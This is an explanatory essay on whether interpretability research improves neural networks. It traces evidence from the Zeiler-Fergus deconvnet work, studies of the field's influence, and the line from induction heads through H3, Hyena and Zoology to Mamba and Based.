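# Does understanding a neural network help to improve it, and do the findings carry over?

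## What it means to improve a model by understanding it

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal workings. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. The output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples, measures how wrong each output is, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The people who train the network can see every weight but don't know what most of them do.

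Engineers mostly improve neural networks without understanding how they work. They enlarge the network, give it more or better data, vary the training procedure, and keep what raises the score. In principle, interpretability offers another way to improve a network. A researcher works out how the network does a task, finds a fault, and makes a change that trial and error would have missed or taken longer to find. This is worth doing only if the change works better than ordinary methods for the same purpose. The finding behind the change is also much more useful if it holds beyond the task and network in which it was made.

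### How a transformer processes text

Most recent work is on the transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has its own list of numbers, called an embedding, which often has thousands of entries. Such a list is a vector, and we can treat it as a point or a direction in a space with one dimension per entry.

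The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, so earlier information stays in the sum. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as a shared channel through which the network's components exchange information. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of more than 200 papers on putting interpretability to use, write the step from layer $l$ to the next as

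$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

The attention term is the sum of the outputs of many attention heads, components that copy information from some positions in the text to others. A head working at position $i$ first computes a score for each position $j$ up to and including its own:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

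where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices of weights that the head acquired in training and $d$ is the length of the two vectors in the product. It then turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one, $a_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}$, and adds to position $i$ a mixture of transformed vectors from the other positions in those proportions. In "The suitcase fell because it", a head at "it" might put a weight of 0.9 on "suitcase" and spread the remaining 0.1 over the other words. The position of "it" then holds information about a suitcase.

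The feed-forward term works on each position separately. Researchers often describe it as a memory in which one matrix responds to patterns in the vector and a second adds whatever training has associated with those patterns. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes at a given layer while processing an input. Unlike weights, which are fixed once training ends, activations change with every input, and most interpretability work on transformers studies them. The additive structure lets a researcher calculate how much each head or layer contributed to a prediction, but only approximately, because the equations leave out a rescaling step that real transformers apply in every layer.

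### Tools for reading and changing activations

A single activation rarely represents a single concept. Networks represent more concepts than they have units by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, and these directions overlap slightly. A pattern or direction that represents a concept is called a feature. The overlap makes features hard to find by inspection, so researchers have built special tools.

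A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to detect one property. To build a probe for truth, for example, a researcher might run the network on a thousand statements known to be true or false, record the activations at some layer, and fit a simple function that separates the true statements from the false ones. If the probe also works on new statements, the information is present at that layer, but the network may or may not use it.

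Patching tests whether a component of the network causally affects its output. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and replaces one activation in the second run with its counterpart from the first. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries the information that decides the answer. The size of the effect is $F(\text{patched}) - F(\text{original})$, where $F$ is an output of interest, such as the score for "Paris". Researchers repeat the test across components to assemble a circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identifiable task. The computation required grows with the number of components, and testing them exhaustively is infeasible in a very large model.

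Steering deliberately changes a model's output. Researchers collect activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones, and subtract one average from the other to get a vector $v$. While the model runs, they add a multiple of $v$ to its activations, $\hat{z} = z + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The weights do not change, so removing the vector restores the original model.

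Probes and steering vectors both require the researcher to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such choice. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$a = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary entry, and $a$ records how strongly each entry is present. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once. Ideally, each entry then corresponds to one recognisable concept, but the formula does not guarantee this.

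### An early case: the first layers of an image classifier

The hope that such tools would lead to better networks is older than the transformer. In 2012, an image classifier by Krizhevsky and colleagues won by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote that without knowing why such models work, "the development of better models is reduced to trial-and-error", and set out to look inside the classifier.

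The classifier was a convolutional network. Its layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each place. In the first layer, the filters were 11 by 11 pixels and moved 4 pixels at a time, a distance called the stride. Some layers also apply max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood.

First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so they can be displayed as pictures. For deeper layers, Zeiler and Fergus ran the calculation backwards using what they called a deconvnet. They fed in an image, recording where each max-pooling step found its maximum, then chose one activation and set all others in that layer to zero. To work back through the layers, they returned values to the recorded positions, discarded negative values, and applied the same filters in flipped form. Repeating these steps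 down to the pixels produced a picture of the part of the image that had caused the activation. To check these pictures, they covered parts of images with a grey square. Activity in a feature map dropped sharply when the square hid the structure shown in its picture.

The pictures revealed two faults. The first-layer filters responded to very fine detail and to very broad patches, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, the false patterns that come from sampling an image too coarsely, like the shimmer of a striped shirt on video. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the stride of 4. They reduced the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride to 2, and when they looked again the aliasing had gone.

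Accuracy also rose. The table gives error rates on 50,000 validation images. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses.

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 design, as Zeiler and Fergus rebuilt it | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| 2012 design, larger final layers | 40.0% | 18.1% |
| Revised design | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Revised design, wider middle layers | 37.5% | 16.0% |
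| Revised design, wider middle and larger final layers | 38.3% | 16.9% |

The revision removed 1.6 percentage points of top-5 error, or about 800 images. That gain came from several changes made together, so it is hard to say how much the visualisation contributed. Zeiler and Fergus ran ablations, experiments that remove or alter one part of a network and retrain it from scratch, but these only deleted layers or changed their width. None combined the old filter size with the new stride, or the reverse. The revised design also had a stride of 2 in the second layer, full connections in layers 3 to 5 where the original had split them across two graphics processors, and a training procedure that capped the size of filters that had begun to dominate.

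Halving the stride also quadruples the number of positions at which the first layer applies its filters, so some of the gain may come from more computation. Widening the middle layers, which did not require visualisation, brought a further half-point improvement. However, extra size did not help everywhere, which supports the value of the visualisation. Enlarging the final layers of the 2012 design left its top-5 error at 18.1%. The visualisation helped identify where a change would improve the model, but nobody tested whether a plain search over filter sizes and strides would have found the same place with the same effort.

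The deconvnet was less widely useful than its first success suggested. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reported that it does not always work well in networks without max-pooling, and that it produced no sharp, recognisable images for the higher layers of the paper's own network of this kind. A later review, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), made the more general criticism that interpretations of such images are subjective and usually come from the method's inventors.

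### When an insight counts as actionable

Researchers still argue about what a case like this one proves, and for a long time they had no common standard for deciding. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard under which interpretability work is actionable if it produces insights about a model "that inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". Insights are findings about how a model represents or processes its inputs, explanations of its mechanisms, or methods that clarify its behaviour. Actions are decisions that people would not have made without those insights. Objectives include better performance, improved safety and better-founded user trust, although some researchers would admit only safety and regard performance gains as a hazard.

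Orgad and colleagues grade actionability on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from "could inform safety research" at the bottom to exact instructions at the top. Validation is the strength of the evidence that the action helps. Early work describing feed-forward layers as a memory scores low on both because it recommended no specific action, though later methods for editing a model's knowledge built on it. Zeiler and Fergus score high on concreteness because they gave a filter size and a stride that anyone could copy. They have good evidence that their changes help when combined, but little evidence for each change on its own.

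The hardest part of the definition to establish is that people "would not have taken" the decisions "otherwise", because this depends on events that never happened. For example, somebody might have tried a stride of 2 in 2013 on a hunch. Orgad and colleagues' tests for changes to a model partly avoid this difficulty by requiring comparisons that researchers can run.

The most important comparison is with a standard baseline, the best ordinary method for the same job. For a language model, this is usually prompting (rewording the input) or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Orgad and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have been "grading on a curve" by comparing their methods only with one another. If steering makes a model refuse dangerous requests more reliably, researchers still need to check whether a well-written prompt or a little fine-tuning would have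 worked as well.

They also test for generalisation. An insight should hold across random seeds, altered inputs, architectures and model sizes, "without requiring rediscovery". This excludes a common kind of success, where a procedure works on every model only because someone repeats the whole investigation on each one.

A finding is specific if the chosen component explains the behaviour better than other candidates do and changing it leaves unrelated abilities intact. If a neuron controls the sentiment of a review, changing it should alter the tone without affecting the facts in the review or the model's scores on standard benchmarks. If the change makes the model slightly worse at everything, the component probably has a general role.

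A further requirement, mechanistic faithfulness, is easy to overlook in practical work. An explanation is mechanistically faithful if intervening on the supposed mechanism has the effects that the explanation predicts. The claim that understanding improved a model requires both a faithful explanation and a better model, because a change can beat every baseline for reasons its inventor has misunderstood, and a correct explanation can fail to produce a better model.

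Few projects meet all of these requirements. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, held at a leading machine-learning conference, 21.8% of submissions were marked insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. Orgad and colleagues partly blame incentives, since a new method can be published without any application, while reviewers may dismiss a working application as "merely engineering". Experiments on small models and toy tasks also contribute, because their results may not carry over to realistic use.

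Zhang and colleagues are more confident. Their survey arranges the literature as a pipeline: locate the component responsible for a behaviour, steer it, and so improve the model. The applications include safety, bias, persona, multilingual ability, stored knowledge and reasoning, as well as more efficient training and faster inference (running the finished model). This impressive range shows that many researchers have tried to act on what they found, but not that their methods work better than the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues concede that current ways of identifying larger mechanisms often need much human labour and do not generalise robustly across prompts, tasks or models. Interventions can also have unintended effects. In one study they cite, changing a very small number of neurons substantially degraded a model's general command of language. The field also has no standard benchmark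 for judging whether a localisation method has found the right component.

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that tries to break a network down into components and causal steps. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats better training and better inference as unsolved problems. It also lists transferring learned representations from one model to another, and "microscope AI", which means studying a capable network to learn what it has learned.

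### How far other researchers have used the findings

Individual cases can mislead because people remember the successes. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the influence of interpretability research as a whole on natural language processing, the study of computer systems that handle text. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers from every paper at the two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, plus the works those papers cite and the works that cite them. They coded the themes of 556 of these papers by hand. Between March and June 2024, they also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

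Most citations to the field's papers come from other subfields, and 60% of the respondents who work elsewhere said it gives them research ideas. Only 9 of the 138 respondents said it does not affect their work. Most agreed that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without the field's findings, but not impossible. Those who knew the field best rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. Respondents thought it mattered most for work on reasoning and bias and least for the engineering of large language models, where 31% called it unimportant.

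Evidence that interpretability research has changed models is mixed. Mosbach and colleagues looked at papers from outside the field that were highly influenced by its ten most-cited papers, according to an automatic label from the search engine Semantic Scholar. Over 33% of these proposed new methods. But 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside the field, which introduced the best-known models and data sets, showed no such influence from any interpretability paper. The most influential interpretability papers are mainly cited as background, which means the citing paper acknowledges an idea without using it. Orgad and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, describe the influence as predominantly conceptual, while Mosbach and colleagues describe it more positively as "a great impact".

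The 33% figure overstates the share of new methods that draw on findings about a network's internals, because the study counts as interpretability any work that deepens understanding of either the behaviour or the inner workings of language systems. One of its examples of influence is a group of methods for reducing bias that use collections of stereotyped sentences, which can be built without looking inside a network. The study does not estimate how much smaller the share would be if only findings about internals counted.

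Other limits could bias the result in either direction. The starting set omits the big general machine-learning conferences, as well as the blogs and forums where much mechanistic work appears, so it may miss influential findings. The respondents volunteered, 41.3% were doctoral students, and only one was an industry practitioner who does no research, so the survey is weak evidence of what companies do with the results. Mosbach and colleagues also deliberately left "progress" undefined. Their data end in 2024, too early to show the influence of most work on sparse autoencoders and steering.

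### Curiosity and practical tests

Some respondents disagreed that influence on other work is the right measure. "Without it, we're not doing science," one wrote. David Bau, who leads an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, argued this view most fully in December 2025. He was replying to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which had announced a turn to practical tests. An older forum dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, had already called for projects that do something useful and compare the result with other methods.

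Bau (2025) writes in *In Defense of Curiosity* that he would pursue questions about thinking, belief and meaning even if there were no practical reason to answer them. He compares neural networks to Venetian glass. Around 1600, the craftsmen of Murano were grinding their glass into spectacles, a very valuable practical use. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into a telescope and showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, which had no such practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks neural networks put researchers in a similar position because they are a second example of intelligence, and one that people can take apart.

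A reader objected that Galileo was working on the great astronomical dispute of his day and did not look up out of idle curiosity. Bau agreed and revised the passage. This change brings the analogy closer to what advocates of practical tests want, because Galileo had a definite question and an observation that could help answer it. The story also leaves out whether astronomy improved spectacles. It is an argument for knowledge as an end in itself, and it offers little support for the separate claim that curiosity-led research will lead to better models later.

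Orgad and colleagues respond mainly to that separate claim. They read Bau as saying that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful, and they agree. They accept that exploratory work is necessary and that only the field as a whole should keep track of what its insights make possible. The two positions therefore conflict more over what results researchers should have to show than over what they may study. The narrower question of whether understanding improves models is about results, so answering it requires practical tests.

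Bau most favours what he calls the empowerment view, in which interpretability improves people rather than models, by expanding their insight and teaching them things that no human had known before. He ranks this purpose above science for its own sake and the detection of deceptive models.

### Three kinds of transfer

Here, "transfer" means that a finding or a tool from one task, model or field works in another without being rediscovered. In ordinary machine learning, the word usually means reusing a network's weights. Zeiler and Fergus also did this. They kept the first seven layers of their ImageNet classifier and retrained only the last step on Caltech-101, a smaller collection of pictures. With 30 training images per category, the network reached 86.5% accuracy, against 46.5% for the same network trained from scratch. The result shows that the layers were useful for other pictures, but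 it involved no explanation of what the layers do.

Transfer between tasks happens inside one model. Suppose that patching has identified the heads a model uses to track who gave what to whom, and that the model makes mistakes on a different task with a similar structure. If the explanation is right and the model reuses its components, a researcher should be able to predict which heads matter in the new task and repair the fault there. But the circuit may describe the model's behavior only on the prompts used to find it, and fail on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those prompts.

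Specific findings are harder to carry from one model to another than general claims. Two networks that start training from different random weights may not store the same concept in the same place, so the 500th number in one model's activations doesn't correspond to the 500th in the other's. A steering vector from one model is meaningless in the other without a mapping between their activation spaces. But the claim that a large stride causes aliasing could hold for any convolutional network, and researchers could test it by changing the stride in a new network without first looking at its filters. It therefore matters whether a paper has transferred a general claim, a specific vector or circuit, or only the procedure for finding a vector or circuit.

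A finding can transfer from a model to people only if people understand it. A chess program may play moves that no grandmaster would consider, and a researcher may isolate the feature behind them, but transfer has occurred only when a human player uses the idea in positions that the lesson did not include. Testing this requires an experiment with human subjects, because benchmark accuracy cannot show whether it has happened. Ideally, a second group would get the same amount of practice without the explanation, since people also improve by practising.

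## Induction heads and the design of new architectures

Zeiler and Fergus repaired the same network they had examined. An explanation of one network can also influence the design of a different kind of network. In 2021, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a mechanism called the induction head in small transformers. Orgad and colleagues cite it as an example, writing that it directly influenced Mamba, a 2023 rival to the transformer. Several other architectures came in between, and later experiments measured how well each one does what induction heads do in a transformer.

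### Two heads that complete a pattern

In the sequence A 4 B 3 C 6 B, the letters are keys and each number is the value of the key before it. The right continuation is 3, because 3 followed B the first time. Researchers call this kind of problem associative recall. A transformer can solve it with two attention heads in different layers.

The first head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token there. The vector at the fourth position then represents "3, preceded by B", and the vector at the second represents "4, preceded by A". The second head, in a later layer, acts at the last position, where the token is B. Its matrix $W_Q$ picks out the current token, and its matrix $W_K$ picks out the "preceded by" part of each earlier vector. These match at the fourth position, so the score $s_{7,4}$ is much higher than the rest and the attention weight $a_{7,4}$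 is close to one. The head copies the 3 from that position, which makes 3 the most likely next token.

The second head is the induction head proper, but it depends on the first. Without the copied information, a search for B would stop at the B in the third position and miss the token after it. This is why Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found no induction heads in single-layer transformers. The two steps work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so the mechanism doesn't rely on memorised phrases.

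Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts, with no change to its weights. They measured in-context learning by comparing the model's loss at the 50th token of a passage with its loss at the 500th. The loss on a token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token.

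"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracks 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed level. Induction heads formed during the same period. The models' predictions also changed as the mechanism would suggest. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

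Some third change could have caused both developments, such as the model first becoming able to combine heads across layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture. In the formula for attention scores, the vector $k_j = x_jW_K$ is called the key at position $j$. They let each head blend it with the key before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $\alpha$ and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. The blend does the first head's work automatically. If induction drives in-context learning, one-layer models should now acquire it and deeper models should acquire it sooner. Both predictions came true. In small models without feed-forward layers, Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads from the finished network, and found that almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

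The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues removed no heads from their full-scale models and had only about 15 snapshots of their training, so they call this evidence correlational. The timing of the heads' emergence also depends on the training set-up. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a longer context slows it. Still, people designing new architectures needed only a reason to think that language models depend on recall, and an account of how attention achieves it.

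### Building recall into a fixed-size memory

People want an alternative to attention because attention is expensive. Each token is compared with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. While generating text, a transformer also has to keep stored vectors for everything it has processed. A state space model instead keeps a memory of fixed size, called the state, and updates it one token at a time:

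$$h_t = Ah_{t-1} + Bx_t, \qquad y_t = Ch_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. In early models of this kind, the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ were the same for every token, so engineers could rewrite the whole calculation as a convolution with one fixed filter, which a computer can apply at all positions at once.

State space models were poor at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two toy tasks to look for the reason. In the first, named after the induction head, a special marker appears in a string of tokens and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed it the first time. The second was associative recall. A two-layer attention model scored 100% on both. An existing state space model, S4D, scored 35.6% on the first task and 86.0% on the second, and another, Gated State Spaces, scored 6.8% and 78.0%.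 Guessing would score 5% and 25%.

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models lacked two abilities: remembering the token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens across the text. They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both:

$$Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big).$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three transformed copies of the input, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The shift memory moves its contents down one place at each step, from $[a,b,c]$ to $[0,a,b]$, so the previous token is available when the next one arrives. In the example above, the shift memory still holds B when 3 arrives. The first multiplication passes the 3 to the diagonal memory, which lasts for the whole text. When B appears again, multiplying by $Q$ retrieves the 3. So H3 has a counterpart for each of the two heads in the transformer's solution.

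H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the toy tasks. Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters on web text and compared their perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely next tokens, so lower is better. H3 reached 21.0, against 24.9 for S4D, 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a transformer. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) credits H3 as the first model to close most of the gap between state space layers and attention.

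Replacing two of H3's layers with attention lowered its perplexity to 19.6, better than the transformer's. Fu and colleagues also put two attention layers into Gated State Spaces, which had failed the induction task, and that hybrid reached 19.8. So once a model had two attention layers, the parts of H3 built for induction improved perplexity by only 0.2.

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 into Hyena, an architecture that alternates entry-by-entry multiplication with convolution filters as long as the text. They took their recall and induction tasks from mechanistic interpretability and made them harder by enlarging the vocabulary. They used these tasks to identify three properties of attention to imitate: its operation depends on the input, it can connect any two positions, and its number of weights does not grow with the length of the text. With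 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity on the Pile, a large collection of text, using 20% less computation. On inputs of 64,000 tokens, it ran 100 times faster than optimised attention.

### Why the toy tasks were misleading

By 2023, it seemed that models without attention could be nearly as good at language as transformers. To check, Simran Arora, Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters under the same conditions (*Zoology*, 2023). Transformers still had lower perplexity, by up to 2.1 points, so the researchers asked which tokens accounted for the difference.

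They separated out the tokens that a model could predict by recall. If "Tim Rice" appears early in a passage, for example, a model could use it to predict "Rice" after a later "Tim". They counted the second token of any pair that had already appeared in the passage, unless the pair occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, since a model could memorise a pair that common. These recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap in quality between transformers and the models built from convolutions and multiplication. In one comparison, a small Hyena had a perplexity of 5.00 on recall tokens, against 2.16 for a transformer, but was slightly better than the transformer on all other tokens. Even a Hyena with 1.4 billion parameters had a perplexity of 3.43 on recall tokens, against 2.41 for a transformer one-twentieth its size, with 70 million.

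In *Zoology (Blogpost 1)*, Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang write that the result left them "totally stumped", because H3 and Hyena had passed tests of this ability. They traced the discrepancy to those earlier tests, which used a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens and required only one recall, at a fixed position. Real text requires many recalls at varying distances, with a vocabulary of thousands.

Simran Arora and colleagues designed a harder task, multi-query associative recall. A model receives A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 and must then output the values for A, C, F, E and B in the same pass. With a vocabulary of 8,192 and sequences of 64 to 512 tokens, attention solved the task at every length using vectors of 64 entries. The convolution-based models needed vectors with at least as many entries as the sequence had tokens to score above 90%.

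This happens because a convolution moves information by a fixed distance. If the answer for A lies two tokens back and the answer for C lies six back, a single filter cannot retrieve both. The known solution for these models copies every earlier token into the current vector and compares them there, so the vector must have room for the entire text. Attention compares first and then moves only what matched. In a test with ten different tokens and one question, the vector has room for everything, so the inefficient method can also get a perfect score.

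Simran Arora and colleagues also tested whether their diagnosis could help improve a model. They took a simple convolution-based model with about 360 million parameters and added attention in three layers, but only at tokens that had already occurred in the passage. Perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the transformer's 9.44. The same amount of attention at random positions gave 12.94, which was worse than adding none. This control, which Zeiler and Fergus did not have, is good evidence that the model needed attention for recall in particular. Ordinary attention at every position in those three layers gave 8.59, the lowest perplexity of all, but the diagnosis showed where attention could be left out, which saves a lot of computation on long texts.

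### Memories that depend on the input

If fixed filters are the problem, the model's treatment of each token should depend on what the token is. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made this change to state space models in the same month that *Zoology* appeared. In Mamba, the matrices $B$ and $C$ and a step size $\Delta$ are functions of the current token. In the simplest case, the update becomes

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t,$$

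where $g_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates from the token. When $g_t$ is near 0, the model ignores the token and keeps its memory. When $g_t$ is near 1, it clears the memory and stores the token.

Gu and Dao call this selection, and motivate it with two toy tasks. One is the induction heads task, which they credit to Olsson and colleagues. The other is selective copying, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among filler. Adding selection to a plain state space model raised its accuracy on selective copying from 18.3% to 97.0%, compared with 57.0% for H3 and 30.1% for Hyena. On the induction heads task, Mamba was trained on sequences of 256 tokens and stayed perfectly accurate on sequences of more than a million. No other model stayed accurate beyond twice its training length.

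The million-token task requires little memory, because the model has to remember only one token and ignore the rest. Real text may contain hundreds of pairs worth remembering. In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, Simran Arora, Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) proved that any recurrent model needs a memory that grows in proportion to the length of the text to solve multi-query recall. Selection helps a model use a small memory well, but no recurrent design can remove this limit.

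Their own architecture, Based, has a memory of adjustable size. It combines ordinary attention over a window of about 64 tokens with linear attention, an approximation that adds every earlier token into a state of fixed size. The window handles precise comparisons between neighbouring tokens, and linear attention covers the rest of the text. The table compares three models of about 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the same data. SWDE and FDA test how accurately a model extracts facts from documents. SQuAD is a reading test scored by overlap with the right answer.

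| Model | Perplexity on the Pile | SWDE | FDA | SQuAD | Tokens generated per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.26 | 42.0 | 73.2 | 36.2 | 1.0 |
| Based | 7.43 | 30.8 | 24.4 | 30.5 | 24.3 |
| Mamba | 7.48 | 25.9 | 12.9 | 28.2 | 25.7 |

Based improves on Mamba by about 6 points on average across the three tests, at nearly the same speed. The transformer is still far ahead on FDA, even though the three models' perplexities differ by only 3%. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, it can hide a severe weakness in recall, which many practical uses of a language model depend on.

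### How the trained models solve recall

Most of this work judged architectures by their scores, and nobody had compared them by whether the trained models used anything like an induction head. Aryaman Arora, Neil Rathi and colleagues (2025) did this with patching in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*. They trained small two-layer models on associative recall with 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192. They then corrupted the key that mattered, changing A 4 B 3 C 6 B to something like A 4 X 3 C 6 B, which removes the information needed to answer. Finally, they replaced one activation between the two layers with its value from the uncorrupted run.

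If restoring the activation at the 3 brings back the right answer, the first layer must have attached the key to its value, as in a transformer's induction circuit. If restoring it helps only at the final B, the first layer must have completed the look-up by itself, which Aryaman Arora and colleagues call direct retrieval. The table gives their results for models with vectors of 256 entries. DeltaNet is another recurrent architecture, and BaseConv is the simple convolution-based model from *Zoology*.

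| Architecture | Average probability given to the right answer | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | Key attached to value |
| Based | 98.5% | Key attached to value |
| Mamba | 90.3% | Direct retrieval |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | Direct retrieval |
| Hyena | 29.9% | Direct retrieval |
| BaseConv | 8.5% | Task not learned |
| H3 | 1.0% | Task not learned |

In this experiment, H3 failed almost completely at the task it was built for. Each passage contained only one question, so a large vocabulary and a longer list of pairs were enough to cause the failure.

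The experiments also showed that Mamba needs its short convolution to learn the task, though this part gets little attention in accounts of Mamba. The convolution is a filter that covers four neighbouring tokens, and Mamba applies it before each state update. Mamba could still learn the task with a two-token filter, but it learned nothing with a one-token filter or none. Based also failed when a long filter replaced its short one. A two-token filter makes the previous token available at each position, as the first head does in a transformer and as blended keys did in the experiment by Olsson and colleagues.

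When Aryaman Arora and colleagues patched activations inside Mamba's layers, they found that the short convolution does carry the key forward, but in nine of the ten models that had learned the task, it carried the key to the next key in the list and not to the value. They still count this as induction because the model first associates the key with its value and then retrieves it. Olsson and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a head to attend to the token that came next. Under either definition, the selective state update, which Gu and Dao motivated with the induction task, handles only the retrieval.

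The dependence on short convolutions did not carry over fully to a second task. Aryaman Arora and colleagues generated sentences from an artificial grammar in which a key and its value need not be adjacent, like "John" and "chicken" in "John decided to have chicken". Mamba was the best architecture on this task. Without its short convolution, it still reached 93.4%, ahead of the full version of Based at 92.2%, and it now attached keys to values across two layers, as a transformer does. Mamba therefore does not always need short convolutions for recall. All these models are small and trained only on synthetic data, so the mechanisms in large language models may differ.

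### What hybrid architectures kept

In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) turned the toy tasks into a design procedure called mechanistic architecture design (MAD). Each candidate architecture is tested on six kinds of task, each needing only minutes of training: recall, recall of multi-token phrases, recall amid noise, selective copying, compression and memorisation. The recall task is the multi-query version from *Zoology*. The compression task is based on an interpretability finding that early layers often gather information from several tokens into one. To keep the comparison fair, recurrent models must have memories of equal size.

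Poli and colleagues then trained more than 500 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Architectures that did better on the small tests tended to have lower perplexity at scale, especially within one family of designs. The best were hybrids that alternate layers of different types. With the same amount of computation, they reached perplexity up to 20% lower than the best transformers, Hyena or Mamba. This partly fixes the problem that *Zoology* exposed, because a varied set of harder tests predicted performance on text where the original ones had not.

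Two ideas from H3 have survived. One is to keep a few attention layers for recall and use layers that need less computation for the rest. The other is the short convolution, which gives each position access to its neighbours. In 2025, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Alberto Alfarano added a short-convolution component, the Canon layer, to several architectures. H3's long-term memory has not lasted as well. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* concludes that the main remaining limitation of this family of models was that they treated every token the same way, which selection changed.

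### How much credit interpretability deserves

The designers' own papers are good evidence that the work on induction heads influenced these designs. Fu and colleagues justified their two tasks with the argument that these tasks account for most in-context learning, and built a layer whose parts correspond to the steps of the solution. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues said that their tasks were grounded in mechanistic interpretability. Gu and Dao called the induction task "surprisingly predictive" of in-context learning in large models.

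These architectures might have appeared anyway. Testing networks on toy problems is much older than mechanistic interpretability. Simran Arora and colleagues trace associative recall to work from 1969, and researchers were using it to test recurrent networks by 2014. Selective copying, the other task behind Mamba, dates from 2019 and has no connection with induction heads. Gu and Dao point out that selection is a general form of the gates in older recurrent networks, and a 2020 paper they both worked on had already let the step size vary over time.

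The main obstacle to selection was also an engineering problem, and knowing about induction heads would not have helped to solve it. When the update depends on the token, a fixed convolution can no longer do the calculation, and the obvious alternative uses too much memory. Gu and Dao explain that earlier state space models treated all tokens alike for this reason. They solved the problem with a parallel algorithm that keeps the large intermediate state in a chip's fastest memory.

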